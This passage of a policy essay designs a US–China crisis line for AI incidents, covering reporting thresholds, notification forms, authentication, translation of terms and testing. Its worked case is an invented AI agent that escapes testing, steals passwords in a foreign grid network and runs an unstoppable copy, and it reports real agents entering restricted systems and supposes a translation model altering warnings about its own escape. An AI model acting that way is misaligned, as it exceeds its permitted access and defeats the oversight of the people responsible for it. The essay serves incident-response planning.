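Legal schemes that oblige companies to report to their own governments might at least supply a crisis line with facts. In China, providers of generative AI who detect illegal content or misuse must "promptly" inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), which is no more precise than Bessent's "promptly". Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer has two days to report even a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has a template for these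 reports, and a related template for high-risk systems is meant to fit with the OECD's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*. Whatever the deadline, it is worth copying the EU's statement that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

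The thresholds in these laws are a bigger problem than the forms. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, mostly require harm before a company has to report. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A company can see that somebody has copied the weights but usually cannot see what harm the thief does with them, because that happens outside its own systems.

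*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short undated paper, has the same weakness. It proposes that governments report within 48 hours if an AI system causes death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or a breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting over an hour. The breach clause might cover the escaped agent by about 03:00, but a stolen model would not qualify until somebody used it. The proposed summary does include "containment status", which is closer to what state B needs than anything in the databases.

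Gomez and her co-authors propose a threshold with eight criteria, applied in sequence. They tried it on ten real and structured incidents and found that five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. Working through all eight criteria is a job for an analyst during working hours. But one criterion works like the WHO's list of diseases. It requires immediate escalation, whatever the damage so far, if a model has helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody has taken its weights, or if its developer has lost control of it. Both the escaped agent and the stolen model would meet this criterion immediately, and it is short enough for an officer to keep on a card beside the telephone.

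### The three tiers in the IAPS proposal

Karson and Koh use their definition of an AI incident as the threshold. They define an incident as a discrete event that "endangers human life or property" and needs an urgent, large-scale response. An event can meet this threshold before it causes any harm, such as a blackout. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

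They also propose a three-tier framework for when governments use the channel and how it works in each case. Neither their preview nor the summary of the later proposal by Godek and Elmgren lists the tiers, so it isn't yet clear which tier the escaped agent would belong to.

Karson and Koh draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which is probably the best clue to how the tiers are divided. The Forum's slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish between continuously sharing safety knowledge, formally notifying others of a particular incident, and responding to it. If the tiers follow that division, routine exchanges would make up most of the traffic, a notification like the one below would belong to the middle tier, and joint work to stop an agent would belong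 to the top. The tiers might equally depend on severity, which would be a worse design for the first hour because the duty officer would have to rate the event before knowing which procedure to follow.

### A sample notification

In the invented case, state B asked at 02:03 (all times are in UTC) about an agent in its electricity operator's network. State A's duty officer sent a holding reply and promised to write again at 03:00. The company confirmed at 02:40 that the agent was its own. The codes follow the New START pattern, with format 1 for a notification, 2 for a question and 3 for a correction.

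| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | A/AI 26-0003/1 | |
| Reference | Your question B/AI 26-0004/2, received 02:03 | |
| Time | Sent 03:00. Agent left its test environment at about 23:40 | Probable. Company is still checking its logs |
| System type | AI agent that runs commands on computers by itself. In testing at a company in state A, not on sale | Confirmed by company, 02:40 |
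| What it is doing | Until 02:50, searching the operator's office network and copying passwords | Confirmed. Your message and the company's logs agree |
| Purpose | Not known yet | |
| What it can reach | Office network. No sign of access to the systems that control power | Probable. Company can see the agent's commands but not your network |
| Who controls it | The company, which shut down the only copy it knows of at 02:50. No sign that any person or government sent it to you | Probable. Review of the agent's instructions is incomplete |
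| Steps taken | Shutdown at 02:50. Company is saving its logs. A specialist from our national AI institute is working with the company | Confirmed |
| Request | Disconnect the affected office machines but leave them switched on. Tell us at once of any activity after 02:50 | |
| Next update | 04:00, even if nothing has changed | |
| Remarks | This message is not an admission of legal responsibility | |
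| End | A/AI 26-0003/1 | |

Confidence has its own column because state A is surer of some entries than others. It is certain that the agent came from its company but much less certain that there is only one copy. State A also needs to say where each entry came from, so that state B can judge how far to trust the rating. A "probable" from an engineer who has read the logs deserves more trust than one from a manager who has not.

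The message has no severity rating because any rating given at 03:00 would be a guess, and ministers would remember it longer than anything else in the message.

The line about the company may need approval from the senior official on call. If he hasn't cleared it by 03:00, the duty officer should send the form with that line marked "not cleared yet" and supply the missing text later.

State B will act on the request first, so it has to be an instruction that a grid engineer can follow. Here the machines stay on because cutting the power would erase the evidence in their memory. A reply should be just as plain about what the sender will do next. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) recounts how Russia used a line between US and Russian forces in Syria to warn the Americans to leave a position. The Americans replied that they were holding it. Russia misread their intent and attacked, and dozens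 of Russians were killed or wounded. A form might not have prevented this, since Russia had already been using the line for vague threats and neither side trusted it much. But the American reply left out what they would do if somebody attacked the position.

### The correction an hour later

At 03:25 state B answers the request. One of its machines is still receiving commands, from an address that state A did not mention. The company traces the address and at 03:55 confirms what it is. The duty officer sends this at 04:00, as A/AI 26-0004/3, with a reference to her earlier notification:

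| Field | Entry at 03:00 | Corrected entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls it | The company, which had shut down the only copy it knew of | Nobody. A second copy is running on a rented server in state C, and the company cannot switch it off | Confirmed by company, 03:55 |
| What it can reach | Office network | Possibly the power controls. The second copy has the password to a maintenance computer that connects to them | Probable, from company logs |
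| Steps taken | Shutdown at 02:50 | We have warned state C and asked the server's owner to switch it off | Confirmed |
| Request | Disconnect the affected office machines | Disconnect the maintenance computer now, then change its password | |
| Next update | 04:00 | 04:30 | |

All other entries stand. The old entry appears beside the new one so that the recipient doesn't have to compare two documents. New START's Format 42 has no column for the old entry, though the format for changing the list of inspectors has lines for previous and new data.

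A correction this important should go as soon as the company confirms it, and here the scheduled update was five minutes away. The correction is also embarrassing, because state A has to admit it was wrong about the most important line in the message. That admission is easier because state A wrote "probable" at 03:00. If it had written that the agent was off, state B might reasonably wonder at 04:00 whether state A had lied.

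### When the sender does not know that AI is involved

State B's engineers may see an intruder without knowing that it is an AI. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. An Australian official looking at the service's logs that day might have had no way to tell the model from a human hacker. A rule that limits the line to AI incidents is hard to apply if the last thing the sender learns is that an AI was involved.

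The first question in Gomez and colleagues' framework is whether AI was a cause. They allow for different levels of confidence, which helps, but an officer who has not thought of AI would never open the form.

The simplest remedy is for governments to use one form for AI incidents and serious cyber incidents, with a field for AI involvement that accepts "confirmed", "suspected", "no sign" and "not checked". State B could then send its first question over an ordinary cyber channel, and officials could move it to the AI line later without rewriting it. New START offers a small precedent, because either side could use Format 8 to ask about a new kind of strategic weapon it thought the other was developing, without first knowing what it was.

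"Not checked" would be the most useful of the four answers, because seeing it would remind the writer to check. It might have helped with the false report about the Chinese ship. But that episode is also evidence against formats, because the standard layout made the report look routine. A neat AI notification could be just as misleading. The entries on the basis for each claim are the best protection, if readers look at them.

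### A field that would reveal a secret

Suppose the agent got into the grid through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. State A would then have a reason to leave "what it can reach" vague, because a full answer would reveal to state B that state A's models can find such flaws, and would give state B's hackers one they could use.

State A can often describe the effect and leave out the method. If the message says "It can take over any machine running this program, so disconnect them", the grid operator knows what to do without learning how the agent does it. State B's experts will know roughly where to look and may find the flaw within days, but the software's maker could have repaired it by then if state A had told the maker at once. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of technical information that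 leave out sensitive details. Messages like this would be one way to do that.

It is harder to decide whether the form should allow the answer "withheld". This answer is more honest than "not known yet", and state B will be less angry if the truth comes out. But if state A uses the word only when it has a secret, using it reveals that a secret exists. The two governments could avoid most of this problem by not including a field for the agent's methods. State B could then infer nothing from a missing explanation, because every notification would lack one. If state B could not protect itself without knowing the method, a senior official would have to decide whether to send it separately.

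A message format can't stop a government from writing "not known yet" about something it knows. Over several incidents, the other side might notice that the unknowns were always convenient for the sender, but that could take years if the line is rarely used.

### Forged messages and cloned voices

A forger might cause a blackout without using an AI agent, by sending state B's engineers a false notification that an agent has reached the power controls and asking them to disconnect the controls at once. People will be more likely to obey a forged message if the real format works well.

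Steins warns that in a crisis, when officials put speed before caution, a convincing fake could trigger a strategic or military response. His examples include a video call from someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv. A duty officer should therefore not treat a familiar voice as proof of who is calling.

For text, the usual protection is an authentication code. Officials from both governments meet beforehand and exchange a secret key, a long random number that each side stores in its terminal. When state A sends a notification, its terminal combines the key with the text to calculate a short code:

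code = f(key, text, message number, time)

State B's terminal repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If anyone has changed a single character, the two codes will almost certainly differ. Someone without the key would have to guess the code, and a guess at 128 binary digits has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, or about one in 340 billion billion billion billion. The calculation also includes the message number and time, and State B's terminal rejects any number it has already seen. Without these checks, a forger could record a genuine warning and send it again a year later.

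A voice call needs an identity check that people can do by hand. Each side might keep an identical sealed sheet of numbered six-digit codes. State B's officer picks a line at random, say line 14, and the caller reads out its code. Both then cross it off. An impostor who imitates the right voice perfectly but has no sheet has a one in a million chance of guessing the code. The officer should allow only one attempt, since three would triple that chance.

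The second check is a call-back. The officer hangs up and dials the other duty room herself, using the number on her own list, never one the caller gave her. She asks whether the room has just called and reads back the message number. This defeats a forger who has faked the number on her display, but not one who has taken over the telephone network, so the call-back is best made on a different circuit from the first call. It takes a minute or two. It also works only if somebody answers, so if the other duty room is empty at night, a genuine warning would fail the check just as a forged one would.

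Steins would add biometric checks, in which a device confirms the sender's identity from physical traits before it transmits. He rates voiceprints as medium in security and high in risk of misuse, while iris scans do well on both. An iris scanner could stop an intruder in state A's duty room from using the terminal. But state B would still have to trust state A's scanner, and neither government is likely to give the other its officers' biometric data, so the scanner would supplement the codes rather than replace them. He also mentions preset signal codes, each with a fixed meaning such as "No launch detected". An AI line could have a few of these, such as one for "the agent is off", as long as a correction could cancel them.

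While the officer is checking the message, state B's engineers can take steps that would do little harm if the warning were false, such as watching the maintenance computer or getting ready to disconnect it. They should wait for the call-back before doing anything that could itself cut off the power.

The weaker point is inside state A, where the duty officer may have a secure terminal but gets her facts from a company by ordinary telephone. If a caller using a cloned voice of the company's head of security tells her at 02:50 that the agent is off, she will send state B a false message with a valid code, and it will pass all of state B's checks. She needs to call the company back too, on a number she had before that night.

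## Shared technical terms and translation

A notification can mislead even if it passes every check on its sender, because its recipients may have to act on a translation. Suppose again that the company is American and the power grid is Chinese. The American officer writes "agent", "incident" and "loss of control", and someone in Beijing has to translate all three terms into Chinese while the grid's engineers wait.

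A technical term may have no settled equivalent in the other language, so two translators may choose different words. Governments can fix this by choosing one equivalent. Another term may have an obvious equivalent that covers more or less than the original, so the sender has to add a phrase showing which meaning she intends. Experts within one country may also disagree about what a term means, and even a perfect translation passes that disagreement on. A duty officer should keep disputed terms out of urgent messages and state the facts behind them instead, since those are usually easier to translate.

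### Agents, accidents and 安全

Chinese writers have used more than one word for an AI agent, though specialists now mostly write 智能体, literally "intelligent body". A general translator might pick 代理, which also means a proxy server, a computer that relays other people's traffic. A grid engineer reading that translation could then look for a proxy server instead of an AI agent. Both governments can prevent this mistake by agreeing on 智能体 beforehand.

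The word 安全 (*ānquán*) is harder to translate because it means both safety and security. English speakers who work on AI tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for protection against attackers. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the two countries converging on the importance of "AI safety and security". The Chinese version of her essay, which her centre at Tsinghua University published for reference, translates this phrase as 人工智能安全, "AI 安全".

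A Chinese reader loses little by that, but translation from Chinese into English can mislead an American reader. A Chinese officer who reports a 人工智能安全事件 may mean that a system has malfunctioned. A translator could correctly render this as "AI security incident", which an American reader would probably take as a report of an attack. Chinese has narrower words, such as 网络安全 for cybersecurity, but an officer in a hurry may not use them.

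Nuclear specialists faced the same difficulty. An agreed term helps only if the people who write the messages use it. The IAEA's Chinese documents use 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security, but Chinese officials called the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 核安全峰会, using the word for safety.

"Incident" has two likely translations. 事件 is any event, including a deliberate one. 事故 is an accident, and often one that has already done damage. China's rules on workplace accidents grade a 事故 by deaths, serious injuries and economic losses. The nuclear severity scale draws a similar line, classing levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents. The Chinese version of Xiao's essay uses 事故 for her "incidents involving frontier AI systems", while a glossary from the same centre translates 事件 as "incidents". In its English text on the crisis line, Beijing promises a channel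 for "AI incidents", which could stand for either word. 事件 is the safer choice, because if the detailed rules say 事故, a Chinese official could reasonably hold that an escaped agent which has broken nothing is not yet worth a call.

The Chinese term for model weights, 模型权重, is well established, though a translator who knew nothing about AI might write 重量, which means physical weight. The word "theft" is more likely to mislead. In Chinese security writing, 模型窃取 ("model theft") often means querying a model enough to build an imitation, without copying any file. Americans call a similar practice distillation, and White House officials have publicly accused Chinese companies of it, as Center for American Progress recounts. Officials in Beijing might therefore read "someone has stolen our model" as a move in a trade dispute. They would be much less likely to misread "someone has copied the file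 of model weights" that way.

Even lists of weapons differ. American documents usually group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. China's AI safety framework uses 核生化导, meaning nuclear, biological, chemical and missile. If each government used its own list to decide when to give an immediate warning, a model that helped somebody build a missile would require a warning under the Chinese list but not the American one. A model that helped somebody build a radioactive "dirty bomb" might require one only under the American list.

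### Loss of control

失控 (*shīkòng*) is the ordinary Chinese word for losing control, whether of a car or a computer. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), acknowledges that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word for AI, and proposes one. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by American experts in the same dialogue, requires that humans be unable to direct or oversee the system.

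The "or" in the Chinese definition makes a large difference in the invented case. The agent left its test environment at about 23:40, which nobody intended, so under that definition it was 失控 from that moment. Under the American definition, the clearest case is the second copy. The company discovered at 03:55 that it could not switch that copy off. If a rule required each side to report loss of control "immediately", Beijing could complain of a four-hour delay while Washington believed it had reported within minutes.

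The Chinese glossary also quotes a government framework that applies 失控 to knowledge of weapons. Under this framework, the term covers a model that helps a terrorist design a chemical weapon, even if the model did exactly what its user asked. Most American experts would call that misuse. The English half of the glossary is also inconsistent, translating 失控风险 once as "uncontrolled risks" and once as "loss-of-control AI risks". It translates 人工智能失控事件 as incidents "where AI loses control", which wrongly implies that the AI had been in control.

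English-speaking experts have not agreed on what "loss of control" means either. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no actionable definition, so in *The Loss of Control Playbook* they proposed a scale graded by how severe and persistent the loss is. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. Their own account ties control to setting and achieving goals. Both are sensible research projects, but neither would help a duty officer who has to write an urgent message. She can write "the company cannot switch it off", which means much the same in either language.

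### "Super intelligence" in one text and AI in the other

In its September text, Washington promised a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing's text used the term "AI". Four days later, on 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If "SI" is just a new name for AI, the two texts cover the same incidents. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

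"For now" matters because the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), which made it due by 28 November. "Superintelligence" was already a term for hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks (Croxton, 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). If the legal definition kept some of that meaning, an American official could argue that the channel did not cover an ordinary chatbot, such as the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship, while Beijing would still count it as covered. A definition that narrow seems unlikely, since it would leave federal agencies with no approved word for most of the AI they use.

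It is also unclear how far China accepted the name. The White House said that both leaders had accepted it, but the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson was more careful, saying that China "respects the U.S. formulation", according to *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Respecting the name does not commit China to using it, and the Chinese text did not use it.

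The bigger danger is probably a literal translation. *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (Mei Yang, 2026) translates the American name as 超级智能, which is also the Chinese for superintelligence in the older sense. The editor's note above that commentary describes the order as covering official communications, so an American duty officer might feel obliged to write that an "SI agent" has escaped. A minister in Beijing could then read that an American company has lost control of a machine smarter than any human. A line in the channel's rules requiring "SI" in American messages always to be translated as 人工智能 would prevent this.

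### Why each side of the hotline writes in its own language

On the Moscow–Washington hotline, Washington sends in English, Moscow sends in Russian, and the receiving side translates. In 1963 the two governments exchanged teleprinters so that each could print the other's alphabet.

The rule ensures that the text a leader approves is the text that is sent. A president who approves a message in English would not know what was actually sent if an aide then translated it into Russian. Translators also generally work best into their own language, and the receiver's translators know which words their own leaders are likely to misunderstand. If the sender supplied the translation, any mistake in it would look like official policy.

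The receiver also keeps the original and can check it. In June 1967 Kosygin's hotline message about the Arab–Israeli war warned of Soviet action, "including military". According to recollections that White House staff recorded the following year, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in the room in Washington, checked the Russian and confirmed that "military" was right. He could not have been sure from a Soviet translation alone.

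A correct word can still have the wrong tone. During the same war, the American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin, and on their advice addressed Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviet ambassador later asked Thompson whether the president had been joking.

The rule slows the exchange. In the 1970s, a hotline message took ten minutes to translate and five to send, so a question and its answer took about half an hour, not counting the time needed to decide on a reply. In the invented case, the 04:00 correction includes a request that the grid operator disconnect a maintenance computer at once, and ten minutes of translation would be a long time to leave it connected.

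Most of that delay would remain if the sender translated, though, because the two sides use different languages. The rule wastes time only when the sender could have prepared a translation while waiting for approval. A US–China line could recover some of that time by letting the sender attach a clearly marked unofficial translation, with the original as the only authoritative text. The receiver's engineers could start preparing from the unofficial version while a translator checks the request.

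### Earlier glossaries

Governments and scientists have tried several times to agree on difficult terms before they needed them. In 2008 the US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists published an English–Chinese glossary of about a thousand nuclear security terms. Their two committees had been meeting for nearly twenty years by then. The glossary gave interpreters and negotiators a common reference, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often officials used it.

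Officials themselves wrote the glossary of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The five agreed in 2011 to set up a working group, which China led, and presented 227 terms in four languages at the treaty's review conference in 2015. So governments did use the glossary, at least as something to show other treaty members. But they made progress largely by choosing terms they could agree on, and even those easier terms took four years.

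American and Russian experts working on cyber terms had a disagreement much like the one over 安全. The Russians preferred "information security", which can include the content that people read, while the Americans preferred "cybersecurity", which concerns networks and data. The EastWest Institute, a think tank in New York, and Moscow State University published 20 agreed definitions in 2011 and a second set in 2014. The presidents' 2013 agreement on cyber links avoided both sides' preferred terms by referring to the security of "information and communications technology". Diplomats can sometimes agree on a neutral phrase like this faster than experts can agree on a definition.

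The closest thing to a US–China glossary for AI comes from Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. The dialogue has met 14 times, according to CISS. Brookings published the American list of terms in August 2024. The Chinese counterpart is *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), written by CISS's own glossary group. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that at a session in Munich in February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 more terms and each defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms in March 2025 and one more, apparently "loss of control", in January 2026.

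The result is two glossaries side by side, although Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, described it to China Daily as a shared glossary. This was deliberate. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, said the aim was partly to understand "why we define things differently". The format may also have been the only politically acceptable one. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned that China would not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

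The two lists are a useful start for a crisis line, but they have awkward gaps. They grew out of talks about military AI, so the American one explains robot swarms and unmanned boats but has no entry for "incident", "accident" or "model weights". It also states that none of the definitions is official. The September texts do not mention the glossaries, and there is no public sign that officials on either side have adopted them. A shorter list of perhaps thirty words, drawn from the fields of the notification form and signed by both governments, would help a duty officer more than another hundred definitions from scholars.

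### What 44 policy documents have in common

Differences in wording matter less if both sides already share the underlying ideas. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared ideas in 44 government and corporate documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. Researchers fluent in both languages read the originals line by line and sorted 430 passages by risk and by approach to governance. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

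They found at least moderate overlap on every risk except privacy. Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on users' lack of information about AI, and moderate on dangerous capabilities and weak cybersecurity. Both countries' documents treated the theft of model weights as something to prevent, which is encouraging for the stolen-model case. There was less agreement about what to do, and overlap was weak on disclosing information, which is close to the purpose of a crisis line.

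Some of the differences were in how documents classified the same danger. Americans treated help with chemical weapons as a dangerous capability of the model. A Chinese state-linked institute that tests models listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A warning about a model that can help with chemical weapons could therefore reach a Chinese official who usually removes forbidden text, and he might send it to the wrong colleagues.

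The findings should be treated with some caution. Siddiqui and colleagues used no formal measure of agreement between the people who sorted the passages, and much of the American evidence came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. Chinese policy has also changed. In 2024 they found much less Chinese than American discussion of models that copy themselves or evade human control, but the 2025 version of China's AI safety framework describes both. The two governments are probably closer on this topic now than the study suggests.

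### Machine translation

The leading AI models translate between Chinese and English fluently and in seconds, which would nearly eliminate the hotline's ten-minute delay. But public tests include little that resembles a crisis message. WMT, the main annual competition for translation systems, used material such as news, speech, literature and social media in 2024, and its organisers concluded that machine translation was "not solved yet". Models have improved a lot since then, so that conclusion is probably too harsh today.

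The competition's 2025 terminology task offers more directly useful evidence. Organisers gave systems lists of required terms for texts on information technology and finance. The lists helped good systems most, so a glossary is still worth using with better software. A system with an approved list would write 智能体 every time, while one without a list might vary the term.

Even when translation software is very good, a person should read the translation of anything that asks for action. Suppose, for illustration, that the notification form has ten entries and the software translates each one correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. A bilingual reader who catches nine errors out of ten would reduce this to about 1 per cent.

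Human translators and editors also make mistakes. The Chinese text of the Tsinghua glossary warns that terrorists could gain knowledge of weapons "if it cannot be effectively controlled". The English text reads "Without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning. A reader of a glossary can guess what the writer intended, but a grid engineer who receives "do not disconnect" instead of "disconnect" may not be able to.

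Back-translation is a good way to find such reversals. Someone who has not seen the English original translates the Chinese draft back into English, and the officer compares the two English versions. Software can translate the draft back in seconds, but it should be a different system from the one that produced the draft, since the same system may repeat its own mistake in reverse.

Back-translation does not reveal every problem. "Loss of control" becomes 失控 and then "loss of control" again, so the translation passes the check even though the two governments mean different things by the term. The receiver should restate the most important line of a message in plain facts and ask for confirmation: "We will disconnect the maintenance computer now and change its password afterwards. Is that right?" Pilots repeat instructions to air traffic controllers for the same reason. Since each restatement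 also needs translating, the officers should reserve it for requests that could do harm if misread, and the engineers should not wait for the answer if disconnecting the computer is harmless.

### When the translator may be part of the incident

One objection to machine translation is that an AI system might be translating messages about its own escape. The company that built the runaway agent may also have built the duty room's translation model, or the agent may have reached the duty room's network. In the worst case, the model could alter a warning on purpose, and a fluent mistranslation would be hard to notice.

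The translation service could go offline during a crisis if the company shuts down its models to contain the incident. This is more likely than deliberate deception by the translation system, which is unlikely on any given night. The Center for American Progress reports that US export controls removed Anthropic's Mythos and Fable from the market for weeks in 2026. Confidentiality is a problem even when there is no crisis, because an officer who pastes a notification into a commercial service discloses it to another company.

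Banning AI from the duty room would be an overreaction. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agent that escaped into Hugging Face's environment. The duty room can keep a translation model on a computer with no network connection, and choose one from a developer other than those whose systems are most likely to cause an incident. A second model, from yet another developer, can do the back-translation. An agent elsewhere could not reach either model, though an offline model could still have flaws from its training.

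The hotline's language rule also helps here, because it lets Chinese officials translate American messages with a Chinese model, and American officials translate Chinese messages with an American one. Neither government has to trust the other's software, and that trust is already scarce. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude.

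As a last resort, both rooms could keep a printed list of numbered sentences in the two languages. It might include these:

| No. | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI agent is still running. | 该智能体仍在运行。 |
| 2 | The company cannot switch it off. | 该公司无法将其关闭。 |
| 3 | Someone has copied the file of model weights. | 有人复制了模型权重文件。 |
| 4 | Disconnect this computer from the network, but do not turn it off. | 请断开这台计算机的网络连接，但不要关机。 |
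| 5 | We do not know yet. | 我们目前还不清楚。 |

The officer sends the number with the sentence, and her counterpart looks up the number without any software. The officer would still have to add the computer's address to sentence 4, but an address needs no translation. A list like this could cover the first few minutes of many incidents, but it wouldn't cover a question such as how the second copy got its password.

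## Test calls and exercises

The printed list of sentences, the code sheet, the form and the specialist's telephone number are useful only if the officer on shift knows where to find them. A test lets a government discover before an emergency that one of them is missing or out of date. The one sentence that each government published about the AI line in September does not mention tests.

### Four kinds of test

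The simplest test is a link check, in which one terminal sends a short message and the other confirms that it arrived intact. This detects a cut cable or an expired encryption key. Because software can run the whole check, a successful result doesn't show that anyone is there to answer a call.

An unannounced call at an unexpected hour shows whether anyone is there to answer, and whether the duty officer can find the code sheet and read out line 14. It does not test whether she understands anything about AI.

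In a drill, one side sends a complete sample message, such as the notification about the escaped agent, and the other side handles it as if it were real. The receiving officer has to translate it, work out who needs it and call them. Drills reveal wrong telephone numbers and translators who confuse an AI agent with a proxy server. A good drill would also include the correction an hour later, because an officer who has already filed the first message may treat the second as a new incident.

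An exercise tests the judgement of the people who would have to understand the incident and decide how to respond: the institute's scientists, the company's engineers, and the senior official who can admit that the agent came from state A. No quicker test does this. An exercise for forty people over two eight-hour days takes 640 hours of their time, while a two-minute daily call takes each duty desk about twelve hours a year, so governments will make many calls and hold few exercises.

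### The hotline's hourly tests

The operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline test it every hour, with Washington sending on even hours and Moscow on odd hours. The first American test message, in August 1963, was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which by most accounts puzzled the Soviet operators. Later the Americans sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain, encyclopaedia articles and first-aid instructions, and Moscow sent extracts from Chekhov and other Russian writers. The translators at the other end can also use these texts for practice. The American staff reportedly avoided Winnie-the-Pooh, in case Moscow saw a hidden meaning in a story about a foolish bear.

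Such frequent testing made sense because the original cable ran through several countries and was easy to damage. A bulldozer cut it in Denmark, and a farmer ploughed through it in Finland. A radio link served as a backup, but the operators had to know when they needed it.

The hourly tests did not show what would happen to a real message after it left the terminal. The line had carried about 33,000 of them by the time the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, opened the exchange of June 1967. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, later recalled that he learned the hotline ended in the Pentagon only when an officer there called to ask him what to tell Kosygin.

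### What a run of successful tests proves

Suppose a link breaks at a random moment and stays broken until the next test. If there is a test every T days, the break is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of them, so on average

time unnoticed = T/2

A broken link goes unnoticed for an average of about 15 days with monthly tests and half an hour with hourly tests.

Duty officers fail differently from cables. An officer may answer on Monday and sleep through the call on Tuesday, so the number that matters is the chance p that any one call fails. If the calls are independent, the chance that n of them in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, the highest failure rate still possible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce such a run only one time in twenty:

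(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For twelve monthly calls this gives 0.22. A duty room that has answered every call for a year might therefore still miss more than one in five. After 365 daily calls the figure is 0.8 per cent. (For large n, 3/n is close enough.)

| One test every | Average time a broken link goes unnoticed | Tests in a year | Failure rate still possible after a year without a failure |
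|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 months | 2 | 78% |
| Month | 15 days | 12 | 22% |
| Week | 3.5 days | 52 | 5.6% |
| Day | 12 hours | 365 | 0.8% |
| Hour | 30 minutes | 8,760 | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real calls, and neither assumption is quite true. If every monthly call comes at ten in the morning, twelve successes provide no information about the night shift. Even if the calls come at random hours, only about four of the twelve will fall between 22:00 and 06:00, and four successes are compatible with a night-time failure rate of up to 53 per cent. The result also depends on who is on duty. With six officers on the rota and twelve calls at random times, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one officer gets no call all year.

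Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so each government can test the other's night shift during its own day shift. An American officer who calls at noon reaches Beijing at midnight or 1 a.m.

Making tests resemble real calls is harder. The tests that are easy enough to repeat hundreds of times are also the least like an emergency, so the high percentages at the bottom of the table mostly measure how reliably the cables work.

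### The UN directory of cyber contacts

Since May 2024, the UN has run a directory in which states name diplomatic and technical contacts whom other governments can reach about a serious cyber incident. About every six months, on an unannounced date, the UN's disarmament office emails the contacts a "ping" asking them to confirm receipt.

The office presented the results for 10 December 2024 at a meeting recorded in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). Of 281 contacts, 179 (64 per cent) answered within the 48-hour deadline, 22 (8 per cent) answered late and 67 (24 per cent) never answered, which leaves 13 unaccounted for. Every contact answered in 46 of the 112 states, some answered in another 46, and none answered in the remaining 20.

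These results would be terrible for a crisis line, but they are fairly good for a voluntary address book that is seven months old. The office apologised for choosing a date so close to Christmas, though an AI agent can also escape at that time of year. 48 hours is as long as the notice period on the DTL.

A caller needs only one reply from each state, so the share of states that never replied (18 per cent) matters more than the share of contacts who never replied. The state figure looks too high for contacts who fail independently. If every state had two contacts, each with a 24 per cent chance of never replying, only about 6 per cent of states would never reply. States with a single contact probably explain part of the difference. Colleagues in the same ministry may also share a faulty mail server or a public holiday, which would make a second contact a weaker backup than it seems unless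 that person works in a different office.

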